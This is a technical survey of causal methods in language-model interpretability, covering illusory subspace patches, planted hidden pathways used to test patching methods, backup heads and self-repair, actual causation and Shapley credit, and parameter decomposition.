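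A rescaling step weakens this argument. Wu and colleagues report that the code Makelov and colleagues used rescales the remaining vector to length 1, and they expect this to make the result worse. But the rescaled patch moves the output by the full 2, so the third neuron passes the test. The diagonal direction also passes, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, and rescaling turns every candidate into that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish between candidates in the small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the two learned directions gave clearly different results.

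They also criticize the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything because their own study of the language model Alpaca found an accuracy of about 85%. They point out that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the right answer's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. On this task, though, GPT-2 small usually gives the right name odds of more than 30 to 1, and losing roughly half of the logit difference lowers them to between 6 and 7 to 1.

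Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is harder to defend than their experiment on names. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction need only memorise one replacement. The experiment on names used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

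The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names and found about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They are right that we learn something about GPT-2 from the MLP direction, namely that changing activations along it can change the answer. But this doesn't show that the MLP carries the name's position to the name movers in ordinary runs, and patching the whole MLP gives fairly good evidence that it doesn't.

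### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural change harmless to a claim when it makes no difference to the computation the claim is about. Changing the first neuron of the small network is harmless to a claim about the output, because that neuron's output weight is 0. Researchers sometimes want to make such a change to confirm that it has no effect. A change is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after the intervention.

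They illustrate this with a network whose hidden state has four values, h₁ to h₄. Three units read it:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if the sum of the three is positive and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. The third unit is inactive for all four states.

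The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs A, but only because u₃ has become active. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the added vector contains what the network normally uses to recognise class A.

The cases are hard to tell apart, as the second B state shows. The same addition gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), and the network answers A through u₁, which some A inputs also use. Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered states to the nearest mixture of natural A states. This turns both altered B states into (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no unit, so the network answers B. The correction therefore removes the A answer produced through u₁ as well as the one produced through u₃. The corrected state isn't natural either, since no input produces it.

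A pathway opened by a patch can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the patched network outputs A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the network would not output C at any context value below 1. Someone who tested only values below 0.75 would think the patch safe, and testing every context is rarely possible.

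As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose keeping patched activations close to natural ones while training DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the algorithm's variables. They then train with the usual DAS objective plus a penalty for the patched activation's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, training on this distance alone reduced the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of their training.

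The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely to become active, but Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule them out. It applies equally to harmless and harmful changes. As with mean ablation, an average of natural activations may itself be unnatural. Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell which unnatural changes are harmful.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit has a threshold slightly above the highest value that any test prompt produces, so it stays inactive on all of them and the model's answers don't change. After an intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and check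 whether the new answer remained. If it didn't, they counted the intervention as a false success.

In the experiments, the model had to make a verb agree with its subject after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", or choose "he" or "she" after one such as "The king from Paris said that". Three kinds of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges or used newly added units. A fourth kind spread its effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination of their values was unnatural.

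Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reliably detect false successes in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each distance measure by the chance that a random false success lies farther from natural activations than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For two common measures, one using the nearest natural activation and the other the local shape of the natural set, the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task and did not exceed 0.62 on either task. False successes on the gender task tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation was enough to open a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often took a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways, but it is still evidence against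 using distance as a general safeguard.

After the patch, their own test holds each later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test identified false successes well for the three kinds of pathway it was suited to detect, with scores of 0.82 to 1.00. For pathways that kept every neuron within its range, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A variant that also checked combinations of neurons did better on some tasks and models but was no better than guessing on others.

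When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, it mostly found the planted pathways on the gender task. The three more visible kinds of pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81% to 100% of successes on that task. On verb agreement, this share of successes ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Pathways that kept neurons within their ranges were harder to exploit and accounted for 6% to 25% of successes on the gender task.

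They then barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the unaltered model and the 32 directions in which activations varied most. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of ordinary DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. Even with the penalty, the restricted version's remaining successes on that task still depended almost entirely on visible pathways.

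These experiments show that DAS will use a convenient wrong route if one exists. To see how often such routes exist, Liu and Chen applied their test to the unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if holding neurons within their ranges removed more than the model's typical preference on ordinary prompts. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of any standard intervention's successes were suspicious, and none were for full patches. Restricted DAS often succeeded in Pythia-6.9B when they excluded only the largest direction of variation, yet none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The model's own signal most likely extends beyond the excluded directions.

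Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On verb agreement, restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of examples, and about 30% of those successes were suspicious (49 of 154 when Liu and Chen excluded one direction of variation, and 47 of 155 when they excluded four). All the suspicious cases came from patches at the last token, where full patches produced none, and they involved ordinarily active neurons pushed beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may react to the restriction on neurons and make the dependence look greater than it is.

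The low figures for the other models are less reassuring than they seem. In the altered models, the same test detected 80% to 94% of false successes through the visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through pathways that kept neurons within their ranges. The test also did not cover attention. Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues already expected fewer illusions, so Liu and Chen's results don't settle the dispute about directions inside MLPs.

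### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Researchers often treat a larger effect as stronger evidence that they have located a feature. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by effect size, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation vector at the same place, even though the whole vector contains everything that lies along the DAS direction. Another recent preprint, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), explains how changing only that direction can have the larger effect.

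Write Δ for the change in an activation vector between two inputs and w for the gradient. If the rest of the network is linear, patching the whole vector has the effect that attribution patching estimates, w·Δ, and patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

(d·Δ)(d·w)

The effects of orthogonal directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

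Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole vector changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to that changes it by −0.207. The halfway patch has a larger effect than the whole-vector patch because it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two inputs don't differ there. The other patch moves that coordinate by −0.354.

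In the network from Makelov and colleagues, when the input changes from 1 to 3, patching the whole state has an effect of 2, as does patching along the diagonal direction. Patching along the best direction has an effect of 4.16, so it would give an output of 5.16, even though the source input gives only 3.

Whether a search finds such a direction depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error that is lowest when patching a direction has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They tested both objectives at the last state before the output, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Patching that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, so they knew how large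 the effect should be.

Directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of replacing the input. When the same starting directions were trained with squared error, the effect was typically within about 3% of that of replacing the input. Only the training objective had changed, so this is strong evidence that the excess came mainly from it.

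Deeper inside six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, it changed the output although patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights at their original values, DAS lost 58% of its total excess over whole-vector patching, while whole-vector patching lost 10% of its effect. Much of DAS's additional effect therefore went through attention, which Liu and Chen's test doesn't cover.

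Tanyel and Ayvaz propose using the whole vector's effect as a reference, because copying it involves no training. Their check has three steps:

1. Patch the whole vector at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and record the larger effect.
2. Report the learned direction's effect as a multiple of this, and don't treat any excess as stronger evidence about the place.
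3. If the whole vector has no clear effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention weights held fixed.

This check is useful for judging the size of an effect, but it can't identify the mechanism. The diagonal direction in the small network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole vector, so the check would show an excess. Whole-vector patches can also overshoot. In Pythia-410M, patching two words of a film review moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the whole review.

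### Which interventions the objection reaches

The objection is strongest against learned subspaces, because training searches for whatever changes the output and can combine parts of the activation that never work together on ordinary inputs. A successful patch along a trained direction shows that the direction can control the output on the inputs tested. To claim that the network uses the direction in ordinary runs, a researcher needs further evidence, such as an effect from patching the whole vector at the same place and an account of which components write to the direction and read from it. Makelov and colleagues provided such evidence for their residual-stream direction. A successful patch is especially suspect when the search excluded the directions that carry the main signal, or when it took place among an MLP's neurons, because nothing later in the network reads most of the dimensions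 there.

Directions that researchers compute without training on the output are less prone to this problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along the difference between class averages had a combined effect 0.88 times that of patching the whole vector. But adding the whole difference to an activation is a separate intervention, and it can still activate a hidden pathway, as in the example with the silent unit.

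A whole-component patch gives the component a value that some input produces. Replacing all three neurons in the small network gives (3, 0, 3), an ordinary state, so the dormant neuron stays at 0. The component's value may still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the network, as when a = 1 and b = 0. Whether a patch is whole also depends on the level of description, since a single neuron is a whole component but only one coordinate of its layer. The objection is a reason to check the results of whole-component patches with other prompts and in both directions, but so far there is little sign that hidden pathways often produce their successes. The objection applies more strongly to ablations that use zeros, averages or noise, because these may give the component itself a value that no input produces.

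In its most general form, the objection applies to nearly every patch that could locate a mechanism. Replacing a whole layer at every position avoids mixed states, but the network then repeats the source run from that layer on. The result is therefore certain in advance and doesn't show which part of the layer mattered.

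## Redundant components and the division of responsibility

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have been enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A test that removes one throw at a time finds that neither made a difference. Mueller takes the example from the philosopher Ned Hall and argues that interpretability research has the same problem.

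Most methods ablate components one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. If two components are each enough to produce the output, removing either one changes little, and the method discards both. This can happen even without a perfect OR gate, as when two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, so that once one is active the other adds little. Mueller also argues that a faster search doesn't justify missing a few components, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then systematically miss those kinds.

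It is less clear how often this happens. Researchers can prune many weights from a network without much loss in performance, which suggests plenty of redundancy. But Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output the same way, their effects often add up, so each is detectable by itself.

### Evidence of overdetermination since 2024

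The most direct evidence comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, in which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small by both noising and denoising, and compared the connections that each search found. As in the three-neuron network, noising misses connections that form an OR gate and denoising misses those that form an AND gate. They therefore labelled connections that only denoising found as OR connections. On IOI, removing one OR connection into a component had little effect on the output. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role in the published circuit, while the AND gates joined heads with different roles.

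The small effect of removing one connection partly follows from how Chen and colleagues labelled these connections, which they chose because noising had missed them. The pattern of roles is better evidence, because the selection did not guarantee it. The number of OR gates is uncertain, since one search method found about equal numbers of OR, AND and additive connections, and another found mostly additive ones. GPT-2 small is not a large model, so Mueller's caveat still applies to the models he had in mind.

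Redundancy also makes the search unstable, because a method that looks for a small circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, and which one it keeps can depend on the search order or random starting point. Chen and colleagues repeated each search 30 times on IOI. When they used EdgePruning to find circuits of 1,000 connections, the circuits found using noising alone differed from one another in about 90 more connections than those found using both interventions together.

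Other recent papers infer redundancy from small ablation effects, which is a weaker argument. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated 15 features of GPT-2 small that respond to particular names. The model still got 98.4% of IOI prompts right, and the mean logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. The paper concludes that the model has redundant pathways, but each feature mattered mainly when its own name was the answer, so removing all 15 would have little effect on average if most prompts had other answers. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single unit changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which the paper attributes to "redundancy, not irrelevance". This inference is better supported, because ablating a block of units together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

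### Backups that stay idle

Suppose now that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the empty space where the bottle stood. Without her throw, his rock would have broken the bottle, so the outcome again doesn't depend on her. Yet hers clearly broke it and his did nothing. This is preemption, and a small change to the three-neuron network produces it. Let neuron a copy the input x as before, but let b respond only to what a leaves undone:

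b = max(0, x − a)

y = min(1, a + b)

When x is 1, a is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1 and leaves y at 1. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change y, just as in the OR gate, but here b was idle. Chen and colleagues' test can partly distinguish the two cases. Denoising restores a component's value from the clean run, and restoring an idle backup's value of 0 has no effect.

The best-known backups in a language model are in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit of GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated the circuit's three name mover heads, other heads began to copy the right name instead. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement and found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.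 Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs. This lowered the logit difference by about 0.85, which is 0.57 more than the drop of 0.28 when the backups could respond.

To find unidentified backups, researchers measure how much a head's ablation effect grows after a chosen set of other heads is ablated. In the OR gate, ablating neuron b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 once a is ablated, so b scores 1, while neuron c scores 0. Measuring single neurons in the intact network could not separate b from c, because both have the same activation, a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0.

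With the name movers as the chosen set, the method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method's ranking depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage. The evidence is weaker beyond the known backups. On four kinds of head, the score's rank correlation with a direct measure of repair was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

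The score can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, since the idle b in the second network also goes from 0 to 1. The real backup heads seem to fall between the two cases, because they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed some of them copying names in ordinary text.

### The Hydra effect and what produces it

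Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and on tasks other than predicting names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and should also harm the later layers that depend on it, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller.

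When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

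Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the output that remains after the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

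Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the right word's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and ablating it raises the scale by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has made up the other 0.29 without any later component doing anything new.

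Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%, but they describe this both as a share of self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, normalisation would contribute 0.09 by the first definition and 0.15 by the second. They also capped each word's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they treat the result as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Normalisation is not the main explanation for the IOI backups, which kept about 80% of the growth in their effects when Gong and colleagues held it fixed.

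### Whether the model repairs itself

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was a dedicated mechanism. The rescaling made them doubt this, because it is a side effect of arithmetic that serves another purpose. Much of the remaining self-repair may also be a side effect. Some late neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes, and when the head is removed, they cancel less. The output then changes less than the head's direct effect would suggest, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

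Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the judgement. They then changed the values of those neurons in steps, from their usual value to their value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step they measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions.

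The contributions changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switches on only when a signal is lost should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of them the contribution to the right answer grew as the earlier signal weakened. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the results at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

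A straight line rules out a sudden switch but not a backup. In the preemption network, b equals 1 − a when the input is 1, so b's contribution also grows in a straight line as a falls. We can tell a backup from a counterweight by how the component behaves in the intact model. A counterweight opposes the answer there, as several of Ahmad and colleagues' examples did, whereas a backup does nothing or helps a little; the IOI backups helped. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task in the four larger models, and chose neurons whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood.

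They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling. This is consistent with the 30% figure, because swapping a neuron's value for the opposite one doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

Opposition of this kind is part of normal operation in many models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any ablation, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had written in five of the seven model families examined. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. It was also absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain why the IOI answer survives there when the name movers are removed.

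In at least one model, backup and opposition occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup response grew, while the heads that normally suppress copied words weakened until they had almost no effect. The backup response is not just a reaction to missing direct input, because cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected later ones did not produce it. Those cuts also made the suppressing heads contribute more.

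The trained weights determine all these responses, so self-repair is evidence about the model. But the same output after an ablation can come from rescaling, weaker opposition or a substitute, and only a substitute should be called self-repair. It is also unclear why training would produce substitutes for components that never fail in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would reward robustness.

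### Chains of dependence that do not add up

Mueller's other warning is that dependence need not carry along a chain, as with the hiker who survives by ducking a boulder. The example can be written as a small network. Let r be 1 if the boulder rolls, let d = r record whether the hiker ducks, and let survival be

s = 1 − max(0, r − d)

When the boulder rolls, r, d and s are all 1. Setting d to 0 makes s 0, but setting r to 0 also makes d 0 and leaves s at 1. This is because the boulder threatens the hiker directly but also saves him through d, and the two effects cancel.

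Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that if component B depends on component A, and the output depends on B, then the output depends on A. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every route from A to the output must pass through B. The boulder example fails the second condition, and so will most neurons, because the residual stream provides many routes around any single component. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer might meet both conditions, but it is too coarse to explain much.

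A connection in a circuit diagram therefore supports a claim about the two components it joins, not about the final answer. Tracing such local links can also produce misleading results. When Mueller traced them for numbered lists in Pythia 70M, the search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected the sample of text more than how the model counts.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

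McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an effect lies with the layer that produces it in the intact model or with the later layers that compensate when that layer is ablated. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, may help. The most influential of these theories comes from Halpern and Judea Pearl.

On their account, a neuron's value is an actual cause of an output if both occurred and the output would have depended on that value under some permitted arrangement of the other neurons. The cause must also include nothing unnecessary. Earlier versions of the theory let researchers set other neurons, within limits, to values they did not have. Halpern's later version only lets researchers hold other neurons at their actual values.

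In the preemption network, setting a to 0 while holding b at its actual value of 0 lowers the output to 0, so both versions count a as the cause. Neuron b is not a cause, since changing it from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. The answer to McGrath and colleagues' question would be the layer that actually produced the effect. Gong and colleagues also held the backups fixed for the IOI heads.

The versions give different results for the OR gate. The earlier ones allow b to be set to 0, which makes the output depend on a, so a is a cause by itself. The same applies to b. The later version doesn't allow this change, so the cause is a and b together, and each is part of it.

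Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the earlier version into a scale. A neuron's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other neurons whose values have to change before the output depends on this one. If no changes would achieve that, the degree is 0. For the OR gate with an input of 1:

1. Ablating a alone gives y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the effect is 1 − 1 = 0.
2. Ablating a and b together gives y = min(1, 0 + 0) = 0, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1.
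3. With b already at 0, the output depends on a. One change was enough, so k = 1 and a's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.
4. No change to a or b makes the output depend on c, so c's degree is 0.

With ten neurons that were each sufficient, nine would have to change before the tenth mattered, and each would have a degree of 0.1.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value divides a group's joint result among its members. To compute it for neurons, we set them all to 0, restore them one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it is restored. We then average each neuron's credit over all possible orders. The three neurons in the OR gate can be restored in six orders. Neuron a raises the output from 0 to 1 in the three orders where it comes before b (abc, acb and cab) and changes nothing in the rest, so its value is 3/6 = 0.5. By the same reasoning, b gets 0.5. Neuron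 c never changes the output, so it gets 0.

The Shapley value matches the degree of responsibility in this small network only by coincidence. Suppose instead that the output is 1 if neuron a is active or if neurons p and q are both active, and that all three are active. For each neuron, switching off one other neuron is enough to make the output depend on it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 0.5, and the degrees add up to 1.5. The Shapley value of a is two thirds, because when the neurons are switched on one at a time, a changes the output in every order except the two where it comes last. Neurons p and q get one sixth each. These values add up to 1 because the Shapley value divides a fixed total among the neurons, whereas the degree of responsibility measures how close each neuron is to being decisive.

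In the preemption network, the Shapley value also depends on how neurons are restored. If restored neurons respond to the current state of the network, b becomes active whenever a is absent and gets half the credit. If they return to their values in the original run, b stays at 0 and gets no credit.

| | OR gate: a | OR gate: b | Preemption: a | Preemption: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
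| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, neurons respond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, original values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

### Dividing credit in real networks

An exact Shapley value needs the output for every possible group of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups, so researchers estimate the value from a sample of them. Gong and colleagues describe Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2020, as averaging a neuron's effect over many groups of other neurons. Gong and colleagues prefer to remove one chosen group, such as the name movers, and test what becomes important without it. This doesn't give a single overall score, but it identifies a failure that others can reproduce.

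The joint effect of ablating several components equals the sum of their separate effects plus interactions, which appear only when particular components are ablated together. In the OR gate, the separate effects are 0 and 0 and the interaction is 1. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the components involved, so each input gets half. For the name movers and their backups, the joint damage is 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, so nearly half of it comes from interaction.

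Another approach is to decide which components count without giving them shares. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a strict rule, under which the output must stay the same when any selection of the supposedly unimportant components is removed, not only when all of them are removed at once. The rule catches pairs that cancel, such as one component that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a rule that tested only joint removal could dismiss them, but removing just one changes the output. The strict rule doesn't settle the OR gate, however. If a counts as important, removing b, c or both leaves the output unchanged, so the rule doesn't require b to count. The same is true with a and b exchanged.

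### Whether a fair share is a causal fact

One objection to all such shares is that fairness is a convention. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four requirements: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes anything gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games. These requirements are sensible for dividing money, but nothing about a network requires responsibility to add up to 1, and under Chockler and Halpern's measure it doesn't have to.

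The shares also depend on how researchers divide up the network. Suppose that someone describes neuron a as two neurons, each sufficient alone. The OR gate now has three interchangeable neurons with a third each, so the total share for what used to be a rises from a half to two thirds, although the output is the same for every input. Researchers face the same choice in a transformer when they decide whether to treat a layer's twelve heads as one component or as twelve.

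The reply is that every number in the calculation comes from an intervention. Once a researcher has fixed the components, the values that replace ablated ones and the behaviour of the restored neurons, the Shapley value is as much a fact about the network as any other average of its outputs. Some shares also don't depend on which rule is chosen. Neuron c gets 0 under every rule considered here, because ablating it never changes the output, whichever other neurons are ablated.

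This reply is right about the results the rule combines but not about how the rule weighs them. Anyone can check the causal fact that the output survives the loss of a or b alone but not of both. Calling a "half responsible" adds only a decision to weigh all orders equally. That decision is useful when there are too many combinations to list and someone needs a ranking, for example to choose which neurons to prune. With only two groups of components, such as the name movers and their backups, a researcher doesn't need to compress the results and can report all four logit differences: with both groups intact, without the name movers, without the backups, and without either.

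## Attributing behaviour to parameters, and editing where a cause was found

Unlike an activation, a weight stays the same on every input. It can still be a cause in the interventionist sense, because changing it would change the output. Watching the network run can't reveal this, because a constant doesn't correlate with anything. Similarly, two matches in the same room both need oxygen to light, but oxygen doesn't explain why only one of them lit. Learning what a weight does requires reading the network's formula or changing the weight.

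Changing a weight also changes what the network does on other inputs. Consider a network with one neuron:

y = v·max(0, w·x)

Let w be 2 and v be 3. When x is 1, the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 6. Setting the activation to 0 affects only that run, whereas setting w to 0 makes the output 0 for every input. Setting w to −2 also makes the output 0 when x is 1, but it raises the output from 0 to 6 when x is −1. A researcher who tested only x = 1 would see no difference between the two changes to w.

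### Gradients and the scale of a weight

The raw gradient of a weight is not a safe measure of its importance. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 gives a network that computes the same function for every x, but the gradients change:

| At x = 1 | w = 2, v = 3 | w = 20, v = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient with respect to w | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient with respect to v | 2 | 20 |
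| w times its gradient | 6 | 6 |
| v times its gradient | 6 | 6 |

The raw gradient is larger for w than for v in one network and far smaller in the other. The gradients are correct, since adding 0.01 to w raises the output by 0.03 in the first network and 0.003 in the second. But w is 2 in the first network and 20 in the second, so adding 0.01 is a much larger proportional change in the first. Increasing w by 1% raises the output by 0.06 in both. Multiplying a weight by its gradient measures this proportional effect.

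The product can overstate the effect of removing a weight. In y = max(0, w·x − 1), a weight of 2 and an input of 1 give an output of 1. The product is 2, but setting w to 0 lowers the output by only 1. The scores can also add up to more than the output. In the network without a threshold, w and v each score 6 when the output is 6, because the output needs both weights, as an AND gate needs both inputs.

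### Splitting weights into components

Single weights may also be the wrong parts to credit. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the input is always (1, 1) or (1, −1). The outputs are (3, 3) and (1, −1), and each of the four weights affects both. But the matrix is the sum of two others:

- A, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5)
- B, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

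On the input (1, 1), A produces the whole output and B produces (0, 0). On (1, −1), B produces the whole output. A and B therefore have distinct roles, although no individual weight does. If the inputs were always (1, 0) or (0, 1), splitting the matrix by columns would give a cleaner division. How a set of weights divides into parts thus depends partly on the inputs the network receives.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) to find such patterns automatically. APD treats the network's weights as one long vector and looks for components that add up to it. The network should need as few components as possible on any input, and each component should be simple, meaning it involves few directions and few layers. For example, the knowledge that the sky is blue might be one component even if it is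 spread over many neurons in several layers.

For each input, APD estimates every component's importance from gradients, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring components, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the expected components, with small errors, in three toy models, one of which computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed how the method measures importance. They gave two reasons: gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed, and nobody knows the right k in advance for a real network. Their method, SPD, defines a component's causal importance by how far one can ablate it on a given input without changing the output. It works as follows:

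1. Split each weight matrix into many rank-one pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output, as A and B do.
2. Train a small network to predict each piece's importance, g, between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1, and run the altered network.
4. Train the pieces and the predictions to keep the output the same, with a penalty on large values of g.

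A piece with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1, while one with an importance of 0.95 can be multiplied only by numbers from 0.95 to 1. On the input (1, 1), B's importance is 0, and multiplying B by 0.3 leaves the output at (3, 3).

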